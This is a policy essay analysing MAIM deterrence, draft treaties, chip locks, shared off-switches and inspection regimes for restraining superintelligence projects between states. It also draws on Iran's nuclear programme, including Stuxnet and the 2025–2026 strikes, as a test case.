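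In practice the attempts would not be independent, because A would learn from the first one, fix what had failed and look for similar weaknesses. Barnett and Scher ask whether each side might use up its methods as the other's defences improve, until hardly any remained. B would probably lose its covert methods first, and would then have to choose between a strike and doing nothing. Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding large jumps in severity between steps of escalation and giving both sides a clear way to de-escalate.

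Hendrycks and Khoja also see the ladder as a way of communicating. B can begin with a mild attack as a warning and do something worse if A carries on. This gives A a chance to change course before either government has much at stake.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment, so each side needs weapons that will survive a first strike. In a MAIM regime, B acts before A has the superintelligence that B fears, and if the attack succeeds, the danger is gone, at least for a while. B therefore doesn't need forces that can survive an attack by a superintelligence, which B fears would be impossible to build.

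Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching device, and complain that critics judge MAIM by standards meant for retaliation, such as whether the victim would be sure to hit back. The critics' reading was partly understandable, because the article in Time said that a rival's destabilising project would "provoke retaliation", and the paper's conclusion refers to a retaliatory response. The September essay is clearer and makes a real correction on this point.

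Prevention has to happen before A's training run ends, but retaliation has no such deadline. A submarine commander can fire back an hour or a week after a nuclear attack, and the threat deters equally well either way.

The authors also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning the ability to establish who carried out an attack. Nuclear deterrence does, because retaliating against the wrong country would be a catastrophe and would leave the culprit unharmed. But if A expects sabotage to ruin its training run, it has a reason not to start, whether the saboteur is B, Russia or somebody it never identifies. Anonymity may even protect B, because A cannot easily punish an attacker it can't identify.

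This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early attacks serve as warnings. Large training runs go wrong often enough without sabotage that A could mistake an attack for a software fault, and then it would not know it had been warned. For each attack, B would have to choose between hiding its role and sending a warning.

The two sides also disagree about who counts as the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that a state threatened with total subjection is defending itself when it interferes. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect that to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their case for self-defence is strongest late in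 a project, when the danger is near and B can be fairly sure what A is doing, and much weaker during construction, when A can still say that it is building an ordinary datacentre.

MAIM has a more modest goal than nuclear deterrence, which has had to work for about eighty years. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

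### Making the standoff safer

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think such a standoff would stay stable on its own. They first want the escalation ladder to be common knowledge, so that neither government mistakes a limited attack on a computing project for the start of a war. The states would discuss what they regarded as intolerable and how they might respond. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some red lines will be vague at first and become clearer through talks, which is one of the points their critics dispute.

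They also recommend building large datacentres far from cities. Hendrycks takes the idea from nuclear strategy, in which planners came to prefer targeting military bases rather than populations. The simplest way to stop a datacentre may be to disable its power supply, which could also cut off hospitals and homes if they share the same power station. Building in remote places would cost little compared with the chips, but companies choose sites for their own reasons, and the huge Colossus 2 datacentre is in Memphis.

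More surprisingly, they want states to limit hardening, meaning protection against attack, so that a rival doesn't see it as a drastic escalation, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. If A started to bury its datacentre, B would wonder why, and might attack during construction because it would have no chance later. Hendrycks applies the same thinking to computer security. He told Frazier that American AI companies have practically no secrets from China. He thinks that securing them against a superpower would take years, drive away many of their foreign researchers and make relations between the two countries less stable.

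According to Barnett and Scher, security has to be good enough to keep the models away from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough for the other government to see what is happening and interfere. It is not obvious that anyone can build such defences. Limiting its security would also expose the leading state's work to copying, since a spy who can check on a project can usually copy from it. The lagging state gives up much less, which suggests that the leader would be harder to persuade.

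Transparency would let the states rely less on spies. A rival that can see inside a datacentre is less likely to attack one that only runs chatbots for customers. The authors' preferred precedent is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed unarmed reconnaissance flights over their own territory. For AI, they suggest confirming where chips are and having AI systems carry out inspections. The inspecting AI would examine code on the site and report only whether the project complied, so the rival would learn what it needed to know without learning how to build the model. In the most developed version, the states would share off-switches.

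Besides inspection, Barnett and Scher would slow down any breakout, a rush to finish a forbidden project before others can stop it. States could dismantle some datacentres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. A state with fewer chips would need longer to cheat, giving its rival more time to find out. If AI systems could already automate research, the states might have to delete those systems too, and Barnett and Scher doubt that the deletion would be easy to verify.

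Almost all of these measures require cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Much of MAIM's appeal is that it needs no negotiation, but this is mostly true of the version they consider least stable. They answer that the threat of sabotage will push states to negotiate. Governments will be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, but the prospect of losing a $50 billion datacentre to a misunderstanding might persuade them.

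### The case against a voluntary halt

Hendrycks and colleagues also consider a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers halt AI development immediately or once tests show that a model has a hazardous ability, such as skilled hacking. They think it would fail because armed forces want those abilities, so a test result meant to trigger a halt might instead lead a military to spend more on AI.

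Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each state would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Verification alone would not be enough either. If state A breaks its promise and state B can only complain, A may decide that superintelligence is worth the complaints. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that without a threat of force, some states would break their word and start a recursion.

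Part of this argument applies equally to MAIM. B cannot sabotage a project that it hasn't found, so a secret datacentre defeats the threat as well as the promise. MAIM's claimed advantage comes after discovery, because B already has a response ready and A knows it.

The argument doesn't much weaken the case for a mutual veto either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and block violations, and locks are meant to provide this on the chips that have them. If A stripped out the locks or used undeclared chips, B would still need some response, and sabotage might be the only quick one. A supporter of the veto could accept all their objections to promises and conclude that the locks need to be good.

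Calls for voluntary restraint have become more prominent since the paper appeared. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier development and to admit more outside observers. Hendrycks had told Frazier in 2025 that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily and that he thought competition largely determined their behaviour. Outside observers would address some of his concern about verification, but would not settle what to do about a company or state that refused to slow down.

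### The authors since 2025, and China

None of the three original authors appears to have withdrawn the idea, but two of them have moved closer to the industry it threatens. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Meta made Wang its first chief AI officer and put its AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. MAIM is aimed at bids for dominance, so Wang can consistently believe in it and run such a laboratory, although a foreign intelligence service might still see the laboratory as a bid for dominance.

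Schmidt, who has started a datacentre company, said in the March 2026 interview that recursive self-improvement was not happening yet and that no government or single company could stop or control AI's advance. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a strategy in which governments keep one another from superintelligence by force, although he was speaking loosely about the whole field and MAIM only requires that a state be able to disable particular projects. Hendrycks's later writing has turned to other subjects. The first essay listed in AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*, from September 2026, is about utilitarians at AI companies. His reply with Khoja remains his fullest recent defence of deterrence.

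Published Chinese responses to MAIM are hard to find, which is a problem for an idea that depends on both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That is reasonable, but analysts who see the same danger may want to handle it differently. Brookings, an American think tank, describes an influential Chinese school of thought, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, that treats nuclear weapons as only one of many factors in stability between nations. Scholars of that school might well refuse to discuss an escalation ladder for attacks on datacentres unless the talks also covered issues such as American limits on chip sales.

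## Views that combine the two methods or reject both

An agreement without enforcement may restrain only the states that meant to comply anyway. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a weapons programme of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence services learned its true size only from defectors. When Syria broke its promise to give up chemical weapons, Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block any penalty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Some writers conclude that agreed limits on AI need a threat to back them up. Hendrycks and Khoja reach much the same combination by starting with threats and adding inspections and shared off-switches.

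In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists weak deterrence and enforcement among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He thinks states could perhaps use diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force to manage a few countries that refused to have their chips tracked. If nobody were willing to enforce the rules, limits on research might fail too, and a refusal to admit inspectors would do more harm.

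### A treaty that permits attacks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. State A's million chips, at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass that limit in 42 minutes. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because it has to leave a margin for better algorithms.

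Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would show its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. This mutual veto uses inspectors and written approval instead of keys and locked chips, so states could adopt it without waiting for new hardware. The arrangement would also include a joint off-switch, because the technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities.

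To stop states from training elsewhere, the draft requires them to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned size. States would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and move them into monitored sites. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the datacentre.

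The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to maintain the safety first provided by a 16-chip limit, inspectors would have to look for clusters of about five chips after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the equivalent limit.

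A state that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days, then ask for an inspection, then turn to sanctions. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, the draft would let it take "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force. These are maiming attacks, but the attacker must have credible evidence, do no more than is necessary, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and take no territory. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and others may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

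Treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state them because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think clear conditions would make misuse less likely. The draft also simplifies the red line by counting any unauthorised project that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so B would only have to show that A's run was too large.

The difficulty is that an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, governs the coalition by consensus. Either country could therefore stop a declared run, but neither could make the other open a suspicious building, because a challenge inspection needs both votes. A formal finding that one of them had broken the agreement or attacked without good reason also appears to need both votes, although the attack itself needs none.

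The Council could work as a fairly normal court against a smaller country. The procedure is weakest in the most important kind of dispute, one between the two founders, because each would have to rely on its own spies and willingness to use force, much as under MAIM. The draft does help the spies, since members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

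Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out, including mutual kill switches, chips that need several states' approval to keep running, and datacentres in third countries that could confiscate them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a treaty limiting frontier AI should end, and assumes that states do not hold keys to one another's chips. Under that assumption, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a treaty that left them too little freedom would tempt them to cheat.

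Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead of 12, because the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty started to build one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But shorter notice gives the remaining members less time to respond. If A gave notice, kept its chips and then began its 145-day run, B would have almost nine months from the announcement to the finished model, compared with nearly 17 under 12 months' notice.

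### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

A 2026 proposal called Multi-Sovereign MAIM tries to address the risk that the central body itself fails. Most frontier chips, whether used to train models or run them, would sit in a few secure sites under a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. All AI research above a compute threshold would have to take place there. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes, under monitoring, and share the technologies developed with them. Quotas could later divide the compute by population and need.

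This proposal goes well beyond a veto on large training runs. Its author thinks that states with equally capable models would still race to automate their factories, armies and bureaucracies, and that those which removed human oversight fastest would pull ahead. Ordinary MAIM keeps a rival from getting a much better model but doesn't address this second race. An organisation that controlled how states used AI might address it.

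The proposal has several layers of enforcement. If A misuses the shared models, for instance to attack another country's banks, the organisation can withhold its best models from A, then all its advanced models, then computing power in general. Harsher penalties need more votes. These penalties cover ordinary misconduct by a member that depends on the organisation's machines.

A decision to deny member A access has little effect if A sends troops to seize the machines at a site on its own territory. The infrastructure would therefore have remote off-switches, which about 30 per cent of the members could trigger in the author's illustration. The low threshold also guards against inaction or collusion by the majority. To protect a dangerous project, A would have to keep more than 70 per cent of the members from acting. A large enough minority could also impose a general pause in AI development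 against the organisation's wishes.

If A had disabled the switches, or a faction had taken over the organisation, any state with suitable weapons could act alone and attack the site without a vote or access to the organisation's systems. The sites would be in remote places, as Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites, partly because they expect that states could shut down most datacentres without much harm to people nearby.

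The author models the organisation's strong executive on the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, little more than two years after France first proposed it. That speed is encouraging, but the Community's members were already on the same side in the Cold War, so a joint steel authority for the United States and the Soviet Union would have been a closer equivalent.

The United States and China would need a reason to join, and *Multi-Sovereign MAIM* expects pressure to supply part of it. France, Britain and other European states could start a smaller organisation, strengthen their nuclear forces, and announce in deliberately vague terms what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. The essay *Coercive Cooperation* makes the underlying argument that states can use pressure to overcome obstacles to a mutually beneficial deal, without trying to extract concessions.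 *Multi-Sovereign MAIM* expresses uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, since a warning that France might eventually bomb American datacentres could easily convince Washington to protect them better and stay out of the organisation.

### Whether the threat of attack supports the switch

On one view, each method addresses a weakness in the other. A joint off-switch is useful only if A leaves it in place. The threat of attack gives A a reason to do so, because an attack would be worse for the site than being switched off. The switch also gives B a milder option than a missile, which makes it easier for A to believe that B would act.

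But A will notice some of B's preparations for an attack and may wonder whether B intends to honour the agreement. A might then tamper with the switch as a precaution, or keep some undeclared compute in reserve.

Suppose the switch has an 80 per cent chance of stopping A's project, and that if it fails, there is a 30 per cent chance that B attacks and succeeds. The switch and the threat together then stop the project 86 per cent of the time. If A's precautions reduce the reliability of the switch to 71 per cent, the combination works no better than the original switch alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a threat that B would probably not carry out might add only a little, and how a modest loss of trust could cancel that gain.

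However, a switch with no threat behind it isn't really available, because neither power would give up its missiles and hackers to sign an agreement about AI. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Negotiators can still choose how much the agreement prepares for an attack. The draft treaty's register lists the location of every large cluster, the type and number of its chips, and how they connect. Inspectors need this information, but so would anyone planning a strike. The drafters consider it an advantage that declared chips are easier to disable, because this strengthens deterrence, but a government that feared a surprise attack might prefer to hide some of its chips.

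If A and B share the sites, as in Multi-Sovereign MAIM, and B's hospitals and companies run on the same machines as A's, B would damage its own economy by bombing the sites. B would be less tempted to attack for advantage, but its threat to attack for good reason would also be less believable.

The threat would support the switch best if states had to try the switch first and could attack only after A had blocked it. A could then avoid an attack by leaving the switch in place. The treaty draft comes fairly close to this by making force a last resort, though it has an exception for emergencies. Multi-Sovereign MAIM can't make this sequence binding, because its final layer is also meant to work against a corrupted organisation. Each state would have to judge for itself whether the organisation had been corrupted, and a state that had just lost an important vote might be quick to conclude that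 it had.

### What a 30 per cent trigger would do

Multi-Sovereign MAIM argues that a trigger of about 30 per cent is low enough that a majority can't shield a dangerous project, and high enough that a handful of states can't abuse it. Whether it is high enough depends on the number of members. The paper suggests that the founding group could be as small as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where one member would be a third of the total and could reach the trigger alone. It would take three members in an organisation of ten, and 30 in one of a hundred.

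In a large organisation, the United States and its allies could probably assemble the 30 per cent needed to veto projects by China and its partners, and vice versa. Perhaps neither bloc would join without such a veto. But a third group, states with little AI of their own, could have a veto too. These states would lose little from a halt and might threaten one to get a larger quota of compute. They might also have a fair claim to a larger quota, which would make it hard to tell whether they were abusing the veto or using it legitimately.

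A bad decision would do more damage under Multi-Sovereign MAIM than under Aarne and Petrie's plan, which spares the chips that run finished models. Multi-Sovereign MAIM concentrates those chips too, so a mistaken or malicious halt could interrupt services that people rely on every day. The author says the trigger might need to be higher, possibly above 50 per cent, but requiring a majority would bring back the danger that the majority protects a project. Different triggers for different uses would probably be better. A small minority could then stop a new training run, where delay does limited harm, while shutting down existing services would need much broader support.

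### Reducing risk at home

Both combinations need Washington and Beijing to sign an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan (2026) also thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would meet to compare what they had learned.

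Sheehan sees this as more than a concession to bad relations. Even the leading researchers do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so he thinks it matters much more that both countries get better at building it safely than that they follow identical rules. The United States has more experience of testing frontier models, and China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. He would share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

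Sheehan also thinks that ignorance intensifies the race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it takes none. Talking to Chinese officials can't prove that they are telling the truth about their tests, but an expert can often judge from the conversation whether they have thought hard about a risk. He hopes for confidence in the other side's understanding rather than in its good intentions.

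In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander apply Sheehan's idea to the government dialogue that the two countries agreed to set up in May. They would limit the dialogue to a few technical problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They say a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, who turned the discussion to trade.

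MacCarthy and Schonander also reject bargaining. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce some constraints on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both expect too much too soon, and that red lines should wait until the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust. They would also keep American chip controls and China's open release of its models out of the talks, since Beijing would see pressure over open releases as an attempt to hold China back. Sheehan adds that a country which adopted safety measures only in exchange for chips would carry them out half-heartedly.

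MacCarthy and Schonander offer as a model the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader already thought this restraint sensible and did not make his own depend on the other's. Their officials negotiated only when and how to announce it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, also casts doubt on treaties, concluding that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. It is more open to designing new institutions, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

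Neither the Carnegie piece nor the Brookings one discusses threats of sabotage, but their approach would be hard to combine with such threats, because engineers would be reluctant to explain how they test and contain their models to a government that might use the answers to plan an attack.

Parallel steps are a good response to the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, but they do much less about the fear that it will succeed. The nuclear statement is a weak precedent for dealing with that second fear, because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine and so neither gave anything up. Stopping a promising training run would be a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification for this reason.

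Waiting also has a drawback, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year, and he considers them almost impossible to reverse. A government that changes its mind about inspections still cannot make researchers everywhere forget more efficient ways to train a model.

The two camps agree more on the next steps than on the final goal. The early stages that Scher and colleagues outline for their treaty include joint declarations, secure communication lines and information exchanges, most of which Sheehan could support. He concedes that safety in parallel may prove insufficient, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. They could do so faster if each had already counted the AI chips on its own territory, which it can do without anyone else's consent.

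## What sabotage and agreed limits did to Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest thing to a real test of both methods. In less than 20 years, foreign governments sabotaged it, limited it by agreement and bombed it. In September 2025, three months after the first bombing and before the second, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran. For most of this period, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted Iran's centrifuges and measured its uranium. Their figures let us judge the effects of most of these actions.

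Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. Iran raises the concentration by spinning uranium gas in linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. Each further step takes less work than the last, so uranium at 60 per cent has already had nearly all the processing that a bomb requires. Analysts describe how close a state is to a bomb by its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the further time needed to build it.

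### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps carried in by an unwitting employee. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes two alternating attacks, 27 days apart. The first sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes towards 1,410 turns a second, about the speed at which their aluminium rotors break. The second slowed them down for 50 minutes. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the operators were meanwhile looking at recordings of normal readings from weeks before.

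In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, where it had never installed more than 8,692. Albright and colleagues think the Stuxnet worm is a reasonable but not certain explanation. These centrifuges were unreliable, and up to 10 per cent could fail in a year. If the worm was responsible, it caused roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakage in a few months, which helps to explain why Iran's engineers could blame bad parts or one another. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced.

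Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by less than three months. Her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) puts the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions. These costs would have mattered little to either side, since both appeared to value the programme at around $10 billion a year. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran on balance. However, a later report by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, concludes that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010, and notes that losing 1,000 centrifuges might matter to a country with materials for only 12,000 to 15,000. The report agrees that the stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By the Cato Institute's figures, it rose from 839 kilograms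 in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Outsiders can argue about the damage in such detail only because inspectors kept their access throughout. Slayton thinks the attack probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium, and Aanonsen describes a common view among scholars that it also pushed Iran to build up its own cyber forces. In 2012 a data-wiping attack, which American officials blamed on Iran, disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company.

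Stuxnet complicates the case for the covert rungs of the escalation ladder. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, model an attacker that secretly sabotages a project so that the target loses faith in its own engineers. This can persuade the target to give up, especially if sanctions are already making the project expensive. But the effect fades as the target comes to expect sabotage, because it blames its failures on foreign interference and carries on. Eventually the attacker gains nothing from the sabotage but has to continue, since stopping would make the target even more confident.

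MAIM requires a developer to expect sabotage. If State A's new model performed badly, and A knew that State B had threatened to tamper with it, A might reasonably conclude that its methods were sound but its security was poor. The model by Vićić and colleagues covers only sabotage that works by creating doubt, so it doesn't count against attacks that physically destroy a project or its chips. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay argues that most cyberweapons work only while they are secret, so an attacker can't display one to make a threat believable without showing the target what to repair.

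### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and could enrich uranium in only 5,060 of them. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the resulting gas. It sent most of its existing stock to Russia. American officials calculated that these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

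Inspectors could also see much more. Ordinary safeguards focus on the nuclear material and sites that a state declares. Iran now let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines as well, and it applied the Additional Protocol, which gives them broader access to undeclared places. If Iran resisted a visit, a commission of eight members, including Iran, could settle the matter by five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even by voting together. The process could take no more than 24 days. The superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is weaker on this point, because either founder could stop an inspection of its own sites.

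Iran kept to the main limits for three and a half years, from January 2016 until July 2019, and during that time it stayed about a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium. This is hard to compare with the three months or less that Stuxnet gained, because a longer breakout time gives other states more warning but doesn't erase what a country's engineers have learned. But Iran gave up about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and no act of sabotage had come close to that. Coercion may have helped bring about these cuts. Sanctions had badly hurt Iran's economy by 2013, when serious talks began, and Vićić and colleagues suggest that hidden sabotage can make sanctions more effective, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

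### Withdrawal, and the climb to 60 per cent

The agreement broke down because the United States, which was trying to restrain Iran, withdrew in May 2018. President Trump restored sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Inspectors were still reporting at the time that Iran complied. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it looked to Europe to replace the lost trade, and then began to exceed them one by one.

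Sabotage resumed too. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion at Natanz in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist, and within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and less cooperation with inspectors. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged more centrifuges, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

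These increases were partly bargaining moves, and Iran might have made some of them without provocation. But the sabotage destroyed equipment that Iran could replace, and it gave Iranian politicians who wanted more enrichment a good opportunity to demand it.

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. As a result, the IAEA still could not give a figure for Iran's centrifuges five years later, as its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium. They estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which they had directly verified 432.9 kilograms. In July 2024, the American secretary of state had put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.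 *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium was still growing that November.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The campaign lasted 12 days, and the United States joined it on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites.

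The physical damage was far greater than anything Stuxnet had done. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, and Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, lists further damage to a centrifuge factory and to plants that prepared uranium for enrichment or turned it into metal. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because of the damage, but the Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, judges that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived. If it did, and if Iran has some working centrifuges at a secret site, the delay could be much shorter than the Pentagon estimated.

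It is now very difficult to find out what sabotage and agreed limits did to Iran's nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart.

That arrangement collapsed partly because of the 2015 agreement's "snapback" provision. If any party complained that Iran was violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned, whereas a veto usually protects an offender. An expiring chip licence would work similarly, stopping the chip unless somebody renewed it. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August, and the sanctions returned on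 28 September, as the provision intended. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran responded by saying it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. Iran formally ended the arrangement in November.

By February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to look inside. Iran had already responded to its requests by saying that continuing threats made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the agency's head advised on verification. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

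This second campaign damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. It seems to have done little to clear up what was left of the programme. Shafaq News reported in June that three months of war had not changed the IAEA's overall assessment much. It also said that the uranium that inspectors could no longer verify would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

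In late 2026 inspectors were in a worse position than at any earlier stage. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that they had visited only the Bushehr power station over the previous quarter. Reuters adds that the agency did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Bomb damage explains only part of this, because thirteen of Iran's declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025. The United States and its European allies say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning even to the bombed sites. Iran is choosing to keep them out, and it has an obvious military reason, since anything they learn about the location of its uranium could help an attacker who obtained their reports.

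This is a problem for MAIM as well as for agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain both visible and vulnerable, but the attacks that exploited the vulnerability of Iran's programme also led to inspectors losing most of their view of it. The attackers still have satellites and spies, and Israel's spies in Iran have been remarkably good. The attackers can probably notice a large new building, but an exact inventory of hidden uranium is much harder to get without someone on site.

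The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it in violation (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The board had put off the referral several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In those 15 months, State A could have completed its 145-day training run three times.

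### The argument about Osirak

Scholars have argued for decades about whether an earlier strike of this kind worked. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that it feared would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. The attack destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never built a weapon. Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq would otherwise have had a large reactor and perhaps some plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

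Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made cheating difficult. After the strike, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium. Inspectors regularly visited its declared sites but did not discover the effort until after the 1991 Gulf War. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the bombing set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path. Ten years after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, using captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons before 1981.

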